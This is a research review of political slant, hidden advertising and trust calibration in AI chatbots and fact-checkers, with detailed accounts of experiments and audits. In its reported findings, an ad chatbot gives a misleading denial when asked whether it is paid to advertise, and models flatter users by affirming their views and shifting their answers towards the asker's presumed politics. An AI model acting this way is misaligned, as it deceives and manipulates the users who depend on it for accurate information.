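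The slanted assistant attributed objections to the people who made them, as a careful assistant would. It was slanted because it always gave opponents the last word, which is hard to notice without seeing a similar conversation in which supporters got it.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, isolated the effect of emphasis by keeping the facts accurate. They had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia. The rest read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had either left to its default framing or told to write from a liberal or conservative perspective. Everyone then answered questions about related issues, such as whether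 strikes are appropriate. Their average opinions, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), were:

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Conservative GPT-4o | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 |
| Liberal GPT-4o | 3.67 |

The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, while the conservative summaries had a detectable effect only on conservative readers. These shifts were small, and the default summaries' effect was too small to detect in any one of the three groups. Wikipedia was only a point of comparison, so the gap between it and the default summaries doesn't show which was closer to neutral.

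The researchers deliberately chose events that most people know little about. In Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), Karell says that events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already hold firm views on them. People also bring many unfamiliar claims to a fact-checker, and may be similarly open to influence on those. The background given with a verdict on a claim about a strike could then affect what the user thinks of strikes, even if the verdict is correct.

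Shu and colleagues don't report whether readers noticed the framing, so their experiment can't show that people who spotted it were any less affected.

### Noticing the content but missing the purpose

Advertisements should be easier to spot than political emphasis, because they contain brand names. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers whenever they were relevant. Each of 179 people in the United States used a version with no ads, one with unlabelled ads or one with a "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained an ad. They used it for everyday tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters, and believed the study was about the chatbot's personality.

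Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were ads. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the bot had chosen them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half the people whose chatbot displayed the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it.

While participants were unaware of the ads, they rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than with none, and some mistook product links for references. Each group had only about 30 people, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. Participants turned against the ads once they were asked about them directly in the survey, and several called them manipulative.

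A user can notice that a bot keeps mentioning a product without realising that someone told it to. Similarly, in politics, a reader could see that an assistant often brings up crime and reasonably conclude that crime is relevant. To suspect an agenda, the reader also has to guess why the assistant brings it up so often.

Tang and colleagues' bot also gave misleading answers about itself. When one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no. The participant later complained that this was technically true but misleading.

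### Seeing bias that isn't there

Even-handed coverage can look slanted to people who feel strongly about the subject. Researchers call this the hostile media effect, after an experiment that Robert Vallone and colleagues published in 1985. They showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps. Both groups thought the reports were biased against their side, while viewers without strong loyalties found them neutral.

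If people react to AI fact-checkers in the same way, both sides would complain about a perfectly even one. But complaints from both sides wouldn't prove that a fact-checker was even, because people on the side it favoured might complain too.

A direct test would be to show supporters of both parties the same balanced AI verdict and ask each group which side the verdict favoured. None of the experiments described here did this, though several came close.

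*Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* compared how people reacted to political news by human and AI journalists, and looked at how far readers' politics were from the news outlet's. People saw the AI journalists as less biased than the human ones, but trusted the AI journalists less. People may therefore be less likely to accuse an AI assistant of bias at first, but that could change once they associate a particular assistant with a party or a politically active owner.

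DiGiuseppe and Robison asked people after their conversations with ChatGPT which way it leaned. Among those who had seen no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it leaned against their party. If people were only showing a tendency to see bias against their own side, both parties would feel equally wronged. Harrison (2025) describes Stanford research on how users rate 24 models, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias. This is even harder to explain by that tendency, because Democrats who say a model leans left are not complaining that it is against them. They could be recognising a real slant or repeating the reputation that AI companies already have in American politics.

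An assistant's reputation affects whether people think it is slanted. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a short warning made more people in both parties think ChatGPT leaned against them, and the gap between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Everyone had talked to the same model with the same instructions. A politician or a rival company could presumably make people suspicious of an even-handed assistant just as easily.

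### The cues people use

People seem to judge an assistant partly by whether it agrees with them. The Transmitter reports on a study in Science that found 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. People trusted the flattering answers more, and often described the models that gave those answers as "objective" or "fair". Agreement is a misleading test for slant, because it makes a checker that is slanted towards the user look neutral and can make a neutral one look slanted.

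A reputation for leaning one way is more informative, as the news outlets' names were for He and colleagues' participants. But even if people had known which way those mostly accurate bots leaned, they wouldn't have known which verdicts to reject. A reputation can also be out of date or false, as it was for people who read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party before they talked to a bot that only argued for the economists' consensus.

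Links and a measured tone make an answer look trustworthy but reveal little about its slant. Some participants in the advertising study gave the chatbot credit for sources that were really product placements, and the slanted bots in Fisher and colleagues' experiment argued in much the same style as the neutral one. A visible label such as "Sponsored" is far better evidence, but many people overlook it, and someone with a hidden political agenda has no reason to add one.

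Remarks that seem out of place are a good warning sign. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, advise users to look for sudden changes in tone or intent, and for products too obscure for a model to have learned about from its training text. Users caught Grok's replies about South Africa this way. An even-handed assistant should rarely change the subject unprompted, so this cue should produce few false alarms. But it doesn't reveal a slant that stays on topic, such as the one in the conversation about zoning.

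Some users in the advertising study had a better method, comparing the bot with other chatbots they had used. One participant thought it fairly obvious that the bot had instructions to advertise, "because most LLMs do not do that". A similar comparison could reveal a political slant in what an assistant emphasises, but the user would need to know how other assistants answer the same political questions, and few people ask more than one assistant.

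## What helps people trust an AI fact-checker the right amount?

A user who can't spot slanted answers could trust every answer less, but they would then reject many that are right. Engineers knew long before chatbots existed that people can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them.

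Lee and See gave both examples in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose vocabulary researchers still use. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that follows. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. It has good resolution if it rises and falls with the machine's ability, and it is specific if it applies to a particular function or moment. For example, someone might trust an assistant about sports results but doubt it about immigration figures.

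### Two error rates

Overreliance is the chance that a user accepts a verdict when it is wrong, and underreliance is the chance that they reject a verdict when it is right. If an AI fact-checker gives someone 100 verdicts and 80 are right, overreliance is the share of the 20 wrong verdicts they accept, and underreliance is the share of the 80 right verdicts they reject.

| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Overreliance | Underreliance |
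|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 10% |
| Less trust in everything | 54 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 32.5% |
| Better discrimination | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 10% |

In the second row, a warning has led the user to reject a quarter of the verdicts they used to accept, regardless of whether those verdicts are right. Overreliance falls by 20 percentage points, but the user also handles fewer verdicts correctly, accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one 62 times, down from 76. In the third row, overreliance is just as low, and the user handles 80 verdicts correctly. If a study reported only overreliance, readers could not tell these two outcomes apart.

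The acceptance gap is the acceptance rate for right verdicts minus the rate for wrong ones. It starts at 10 points, falls to 7.5 if the user trusts every verdict less, and rises to 30 if the user gets better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, so it distinguishes the two changes.

### Explanations and evidence

An explanation should help, because it gives the user reasoning to judge. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be as misleading as possible. GPT-3.5 read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and gave the right verdict 78% of the time. Participants saw different kinds of help, in groups of 16.

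| What participants saw | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When GPT-3.5 was wrong about a claim, people who saw one explanation accepted its answer 65% of the time. They would have done better with no help. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 called it false that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx.

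Showing arguments for both sides cut people's agreement with GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts from 65% to 44%, but also cut their agreement with its right ones from 87% to 73%. The gap between the two rates grew from 22 to 29 points, so people became a little better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. But because they gained 21 points of accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong and lost 14 where it was right, two-sided explanations would raise overall accuracy only for a model that was wrong more than 40% of the time. The slanted bots in He and colleagues' study were wrong far less often. The Wikipedia passages alone gave the widest gap, 33 points, but people needed about two and a half minutes per claim to read them, compared with one minute for an explanation. All these differences are rough because the groups were small.

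A larger experiment also found that explanations raise trust in both right and wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard questions with answers from a fictional assistant. They preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their analysis plan in advance. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Links to sources raised agreement with right answers to 73% but lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%. People agreed more with right answers than with wrong ones only when the answers came with links.

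That benefit probably depends on good links. The links in this experiment were real and mostly relevant, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. Most participants in this experiment (189 of 308) also never clicked a link.

People may use evidence more when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents one click away on the same page as an AI system's verdict. The 208 participants overwhelmingly called the documents the most useful information they had, and those who trusted the system less relied more on the documents. Participants also tried to judge each source's reliability, even though the researchers had removed the sources' names.

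### Saying how sure the model is

The probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers can predict its mistakes better than people reading those answers can. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, using three models and two measures.

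The first measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence. It takes the size of the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, then averages the gaps, weighted by group size. This measures calibration in Lee and See's sense. The second, the area under the curve (AUC), is closer to resolution. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

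The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

The second experiment also used answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers selected the answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because people who doubted one option still didn't know which of the others to pick. Doubt is more useful with a fact-checker, because a user who doubts a verdict can put off believing or sharing the claim.

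How an AI shows its uncertainty matters too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more but did not help them detect its errors. Marking it on the relationships between items in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they treated the AI's own estimate of its reliability as a substitute for checking.

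Wording that accurately reflects a model's confidence might not warn users that the model is slanted. Training that biases its verdicts against one side could also make it confident in those verdicts.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A person who has already thought about a claim can compare the AI's verdict with their own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied this idea before chatbots were common. They showed 199 people in the United States photographs of meals and asked which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

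When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% for the slower designs. They answered 8% of those questions correctly with immediate advice and 27% with the slower designs, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

Accuracy across all the questions barely changed, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with the slower designs. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on questions with correct suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. The gap between how often people accepted good and bad advice therefore widened from roughly 8 points to 19, but people also rejected slightly more good advice.

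They also disliked the extra effort, and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental tasks benefited more on the full task, which involved finding the right ingredient to remove and choosing a replacement. Few users seem likely to adopt this habit unprompted. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed 22 people checking articles based on data. Thirteen preferred to let the AI assess the articles first and then decide for themselves, while six worked manually first and used the AI as a supplement.

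People who judge a political headline before consulting an AI fact-checker can still be misled by a wrong verdict. Everyone in He and colleagues' experiments rated their trust in a headline before consulting a bot, yet wrong verdicts still lowered their trust in true headlines. The effect might have been larger without that first rating, but the experiments had no comparison group that skipped it.

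### Learning how a model works

AI literacy training might help people recognise why a fluent answer can mislead. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate example answers and then choose the responses that human raters would prefer. The researchers randomly assigned 274 people in the United States to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no stated reason, or recommended hotels while promoting certain ones.

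The players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by the chatbot than the people who had watched the video. If the chatbot persuaded half the people who had watched the video, it would persuade about 37% of the players. The result only just reached statistical significance.

Success rates were lower in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the game may have made people harder to persuade without making them better judges of when to agree. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity than video watchers did ($72 against $62 on average) and less to the chatbot with no stated reason ($43 against $61), which hints at better judgement. But this compares only the few people in each group whom the chatbots had persuaded. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount after the game and the video, perhaps because both discussed AI's limitations. None of the tasks involved checking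 a claim, so any benefit for fact-checking is still a guess.

### Warnings about political bias

General literacy doesn't help users see which way a particular assistant leans, but a warning can. The warnings in the autocomplete study failed, but the strongest one in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a preregistered experiment run in December 2025 and January 2026, cut persuasion by 28%. One of two milder warnings kept the claim that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party but left out the material about OpenAI's chief executive, and it cut persuasion by 23%.

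The other milder warning said only that AI systems may be biased and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as a final authority. It made no detectable difference. Many chatbots display a similarly general notice that they can make mistakes, which may have just as little effect.

The experiment can't show whether the more specific warnings made people better at telling when the bot was right or only harder to persuade, because the bot always argued for the economists' consensus. A fuller test would randomly vary both the warning and whether the bot was right, then measure whether the warning widened the gap between how often people accepted the bot's correct claims and how often they accepted its incorrect ones.

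One comparison suggests that people discounted the bot whichever way it argued. Some participants held a misconception that went against their own party's usual policies. For example, some Republicans thought rent control improves affordable housing. A Republican who believes that ChatGPT leans left should find it more credible when it argues against rent control, because that argument runs against the supposed bias. Yet the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the participant's party. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not design the comparison to test how people use information about the direction of a bot's bias, and their classification of party positions is rough.

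The strongest warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general. Both changes would be a loss for someone whose assistant was accurate and even-handed.

### Knowing which side the errors hurt

Most of this research tries to match people's trust to how often an AI is right, but that rate doesn't show whether its errors favor one side. For example, the slanted checker described earlier gets 85% of true claims right but makes all its mistakes on side A's. Someone who is 85% confident in each of its verdicts on true claims has a calibration error of zero, yet they are 15 points too confident about its verdicts on A's claims and 15 points too doubtful about those on B's.

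If this user learned only that the errors fall on side A, they could lower their confidence to 70% for A's claims and raise it to 100% for B's. Their AUC would rise from 0.5 to 0.79 (counting ties as half), even if they knew nothing more about any individual claim. That is well above the 0.60 that participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study reached by reading explanations, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

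Trust that differs between the two sides' claims is specific in Lee and See's sense. They also separated three grounds for trust: a machine's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. For human sources, purpose includes whether someone has a motive to lie. An agenda is a question of purpose, but apart from the warning about ChatGPT's political bias, these experiments gave people information about performance or process.

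He and colleagues come closest to measuring how trust varies with the political side of a claim, because they recorded how far each headline was from each participant's politics. But their main statistical model estimates the effects of the bot's verdict and of this distance separately, so it can't show whether people accept a wrong verdict more readily when it hurts the other party. Showing that would require measuring how often supporters of each party accept wrong verdicts against their own party and against the other.

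## What do audits of political slant in AI models measure and find?

Learning which side an assistant favours takes far more answers than one user ever sees. Researchers collect them in slant audits, putting many chosen questions to a model and scoring the answers for political tilt. Most audits have found that leading models lean left by American standards, but their estimates of how far vary, largely because they score different things. Nearly all of them use questions about policies and values, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model judges factual claims.

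### Fixed questionnaires

The simplest audits give a model a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 propositions to agree or disagree with. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave this test to six models and scored each answer from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The models' average scores ranged from −1.23 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 to −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick.

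Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-wing propositions in the quiz and 20 left-wing ones, so a model that mildly agreed with everything would score about +0.26, slightly right of center. This makes it hard to dismiss the models' left-wing scores as a product of the quiz.

They also used 1,540 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, which let them compare each model with real Democrats and Republicans. Their measure, Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps people would have to move along the answer scale to match the model. Suppose a question has four options, from strong support to strong opposition, and Democrats split 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% across them, while Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A model that picks the second option is 0.7 steps from the Democrats and 1.2 from the Republicans, so the question counts as "closer to Democrats".

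All six models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of the questions, and on 70–77% of the 500 that divided the parties most. A near tie counts as much as a wide gap, so these percentages don't measure how much closer a model was to one party than the other.

Quizzes are useful for tracking change because the questions stay the same. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes quizzes given to seven chatbots, in which only Grok's answers had moved noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. But people rarely ask an assistant multiple-choice questions, and models often take a different position when they can write freely.

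### Requests people actually make

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the *IssueBench* test from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", then combined every request with every issue in neutral, positive and negative wordings. This gave 2.49 million prompts, of which they used about a quarter. A separate model labelled each response as a refusal or rated it on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly critical.

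The researchers counted a model as having a default stance if at least half its texts on a neutrally worded issue got the same label. All eight models had one on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues, staying neutral on 69 and regularly taking a side on 111. Some of those 111 stances are uncontroversial, such as its opposition to domestic violence. But it also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans, while staying neutral on the ethics of abortion.

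To see whether these stances favoured a party, Röttger and colleagues matched 20 issues with votes by Democrats and Republicans on the website iSideWith. They scored each party on each issue by subtracting the share against from the share in favour, so a group split 70–30 in favour would score +0.4. They scored the models' texts the same way. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. On average, their scores differed from Democrats' by about 0.3 and from Republicans' by about 0.8.

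A model can be closer to Democrats without agreeing with them. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models scored around −0.5. The comparison is also rough, because iSideWith's voters are volunteers and 20 issues may not represent American politics. The models date from November 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

One finding is that the more favourably GPT-4o-mini wrote about an issue by default, the less often it produced a wholly critical text when asked for criticism. A user who asks a slanted model for the other side may therefore get a weaker version of it.

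The same method produced a different result in Sweden. Before the 2026 election, researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 issues and compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the models favoured no single party and usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT was mostly neutral, while Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. The issues and models differ from those in *IssueBench*, so the results don't prove that the same model can be left-wing by American standards and centrist by Swedish ones. They do show why a claim that a model "leans left" should specify the country whose politics it is being compared with.

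In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), Osman, Kutlu and colleagues extended this kind of test to 23 countries. They collected 4,600 posts from X, half from politicians in each country's ruling bloc and half from the opposition. They then asked nine models to respond to each post in seven ways, including a reply and a comment on a quoted post. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party.

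When an audit uses real posts instead of matched questions, a model that supports more of the opposition's posts may favour the opposition, or the government's politicians may have posted more extreme things that month. Osman and colleagues also discarded cases where a model's stance changed too much between the seven formats. That makes the remaining stances more reliable, but it hides how often a user could get the opposite response by asking differently.

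### Readers as judges

In the audits so far, researchers or their software decided which answers were left-wing. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead left this to 10,007 Americans, who compared pairs of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Each person made 18 judgements, for a total of 180,126.

On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Harrison reports that the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. On average, readers rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral. They saw xAI's models as having the second-strongest left-wing slant, despite the company's promises of unbiased answers.

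Readers can notice omissions that a quiz can't measure. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and readers judged it left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers described more of the disagreement and readers saw less slant.

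But readers can notice that an argument is missing only if they already know it, and a factually correct answer may still seem biased to them. Hall accepts this and calls neutrality "not a panacea". The ratings also don't show whether a company intended any slant. When OpenAI responded to the study, the researchers told Fox Business that they had measured how users perceive a model's default slant, not companies' motives.

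### Developers grading their own models

AI companies have designed audits too. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a swap test, which compares a model's answers to two requests that differ only in political side. One request might ask for an essay defending Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an essay defending Republicans'. Anthropic sent 1,350 such pairs to six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

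By this measure, 97% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairs were even-handed, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Separate scores covered refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

Swap tests have the advantage of not requiring agreement about where the political centre is. But a model that writes equally good essays for both sides on request may still take one side when the prompt doesn't specify one. So a model could score well on a swap test and still have the left lean that *IssueBench* found.

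OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test closer to ordinary conversation. The test has five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The model GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving personal political opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

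OpenAI's worst score was 0.138, for its o3 model, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, a tenth of those could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%.

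OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems choose the sources. That is a sensible way to isolate the model, but fact-checks of recent news usually depend on web search.

These companies grade their own work. They choose the questions, define a fair answer, supply the grader and decide whether to publish. They also train their models to meet the same definition. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that don't identify it as either liberal or conservative, and OpenAI's grading rules follow its published standards for ChatGPT. A good score means that a model meets its maker's idea of fairness, which outsiders may not share.

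Anthropic reduced this problem by publishing its prompts and grading instructions, and two rivals finished slightly ahead of its own models. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness grades, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Still, two models can agree because they share a blind spot. An Anthropic appendix also shows how much the grades depend on the grader. On a sample of 250 prompts, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely said the issue was complex, while Claude failed them.

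The setup may also have helped Claude, because Anthropic gave it a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt.

### How 80% became 16%

A dispute in 2026 shows how much an auditor's choices can change the result. In June, The Washington Post asked six models the 30 questions from the readers' study. A reporter sorted the answers by hand according to whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 24 answers (80%), both sides in five and only right-leaning arguments in one.

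The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the other left-only rates: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the social network Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

A critic who reran the test got similar results for GPT-5.5, at least with The Post's instructions. The Post had told models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person and not give "the essay" a title. The critic then removed parts of the test one at a time.

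| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Also without the other instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

The thirty-word limit leaves room for one argument, so a model that would give the left's case and then the right's may have to stop after the first. Which side it puts first is still evidence of slant, but weaker evidence than leaving the other side out of a full answer. In the readers' study, which had used the same questions with longer answers, readers rated DeepSeek's earlier models as close to neutral.

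The reason the other instructions mattered so much is less clear. The critic tested them separately and suspected that the word "essay" was responsible, since people usually write essays to argue for something, but the differences were too small to confirm this.

In the last step, the critic kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One of the original questions asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would probably reject it. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, which counted as balance.

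The published percentages are consistent with 30 questions before this step and 19 after it, each asked five times, which makes 150 answers and then 95. If so, the 11 dropped questions had supplied 36 of the 51 left-only answers that GPT-5.5 had before this step. The critic had narrowed the test to disputes that divide the parties, which is reasonable, but this didn't make GPT-5.5 any more balanced, and a different cut-off would have given a different figure.

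A left lean remained. The critic also scored which side GPT-5.5 seemed to prefer in the same 95 answers, 81% of which included arguments from both sides. About 73% of the 95 answers showed at least some preference for the left, though only 21% failed to present the right's arguments properly. Judged as a whole, 67% were left of centre, most of them moderately so. Claude Opus 4.8 was more balanced, with 16% of its answers centre-left and 81% even-handed. This scoring too was done by models from companies under test, OpenAI and Anthropic, although the critic checked a sample by hand.

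The Post's 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT would leave out the right's arguments in an ordinary conversation. But the word limit is less artificial for fact-checking than the critic suggests, because Grok's public replies on X are also short and leave little room for a second view.

### When a model has to choose

In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, told models to name, without hedging, one candidate in each of nearly 500 US elections. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

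These percentages leave out refusals. In Taiwan, 林 (2026) analyzed Convovo's data in *AI也有政黨傾向？* and found that GPT had refused 313 of 1,437 requests and Grok had refused 375. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three attempts in 441 of 479 races. The consumer apps for both models refused the original question. OpenAI objected that a test through its developer interface doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users see.

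That objection is fair about voting advice. But a preference that appears only under pressure could still affect what a model emphasises when it isn't allowed to choose, and Convovo's test can't show whether it does.

Grok's results are especially hard to reconcile. Readers rated xAI's models among the most left-leaning in 2025, but Grok 4 was almost perfectly even-handed in Anthropic's swap test. In The Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though it gave left-only answers even more often. A few months later, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans almost every time. Nobody has run all of these tests on one version, so the results may differ because xAI moved the model to the right between versions or because the tests measure different things.

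The Decoder noticed that Grok gave only the right-leaning view on transgender rights, which matched Elon Musk's public position, and inferred that someone had intervened deliberately. That is possible, but Grok's searches for Musk's opinions looked just as suspicious in July 2025, and xAI apparently had not ordered them.

### How answers depend on who asks

The results of an audit apply to other people only if the model answers them as it answers the auditor. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this with 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They asked the same questions both with no introduction and after a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

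On the 500 most partisan Pew questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats changed as follows.

| Who is asking | Closer to Democrats, range across six models |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models were left of centre by default and moved right of centre for the conservative. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six crossed the midpoint, but GPT-4o stayed slightly to the left of it.

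Measured by Wasserstein distance, the models moved about eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. A ceiling effect probably explains most of the gap, because a model that already sides with Democrats on 74% of questions can rise by only 26 points but can fall by 74. Using the middle of each range in the table, the models moved about 58% of the available distance for the progressive and about 61% for the conservative, so by this measure they adapted to both about equally.

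Törnberg and Schimmel add that the models furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign of accommodation. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only six models, and a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same position.

They also argue that models guess who is asking even when users don't identify themselves. When asked to describe the person behind a question that came with no introduction, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. When asked what that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. Some of the apparent left lean could therefore be sycophancy towards an imagined academic.

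The researchers' own follow-up suggests that this accounts for only a small part of the lean. When the asker was "an ordinary American" or a retiree filling in a survey, answers moved slightly to the right, by less than a tenth of the shift for a conservative Republican. So users who reveal nothing about their politics would probably still get the default lean, though it isn't fixed for every user. A more useful audit would report both the default position and how far it moves for different askers.

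Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the conservative introduction may also have worked partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used subtler signals with ten models in the US, UK and Australia. Changing only a loaded term, such as "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants", reversed which side the model took in 16.9% of paired questions for models with publicly available weights and 4.2% for closed ones. When they instead gave models a short biography of the user, answers shifted towards the user's stated ideology, whether liberal or conservative.

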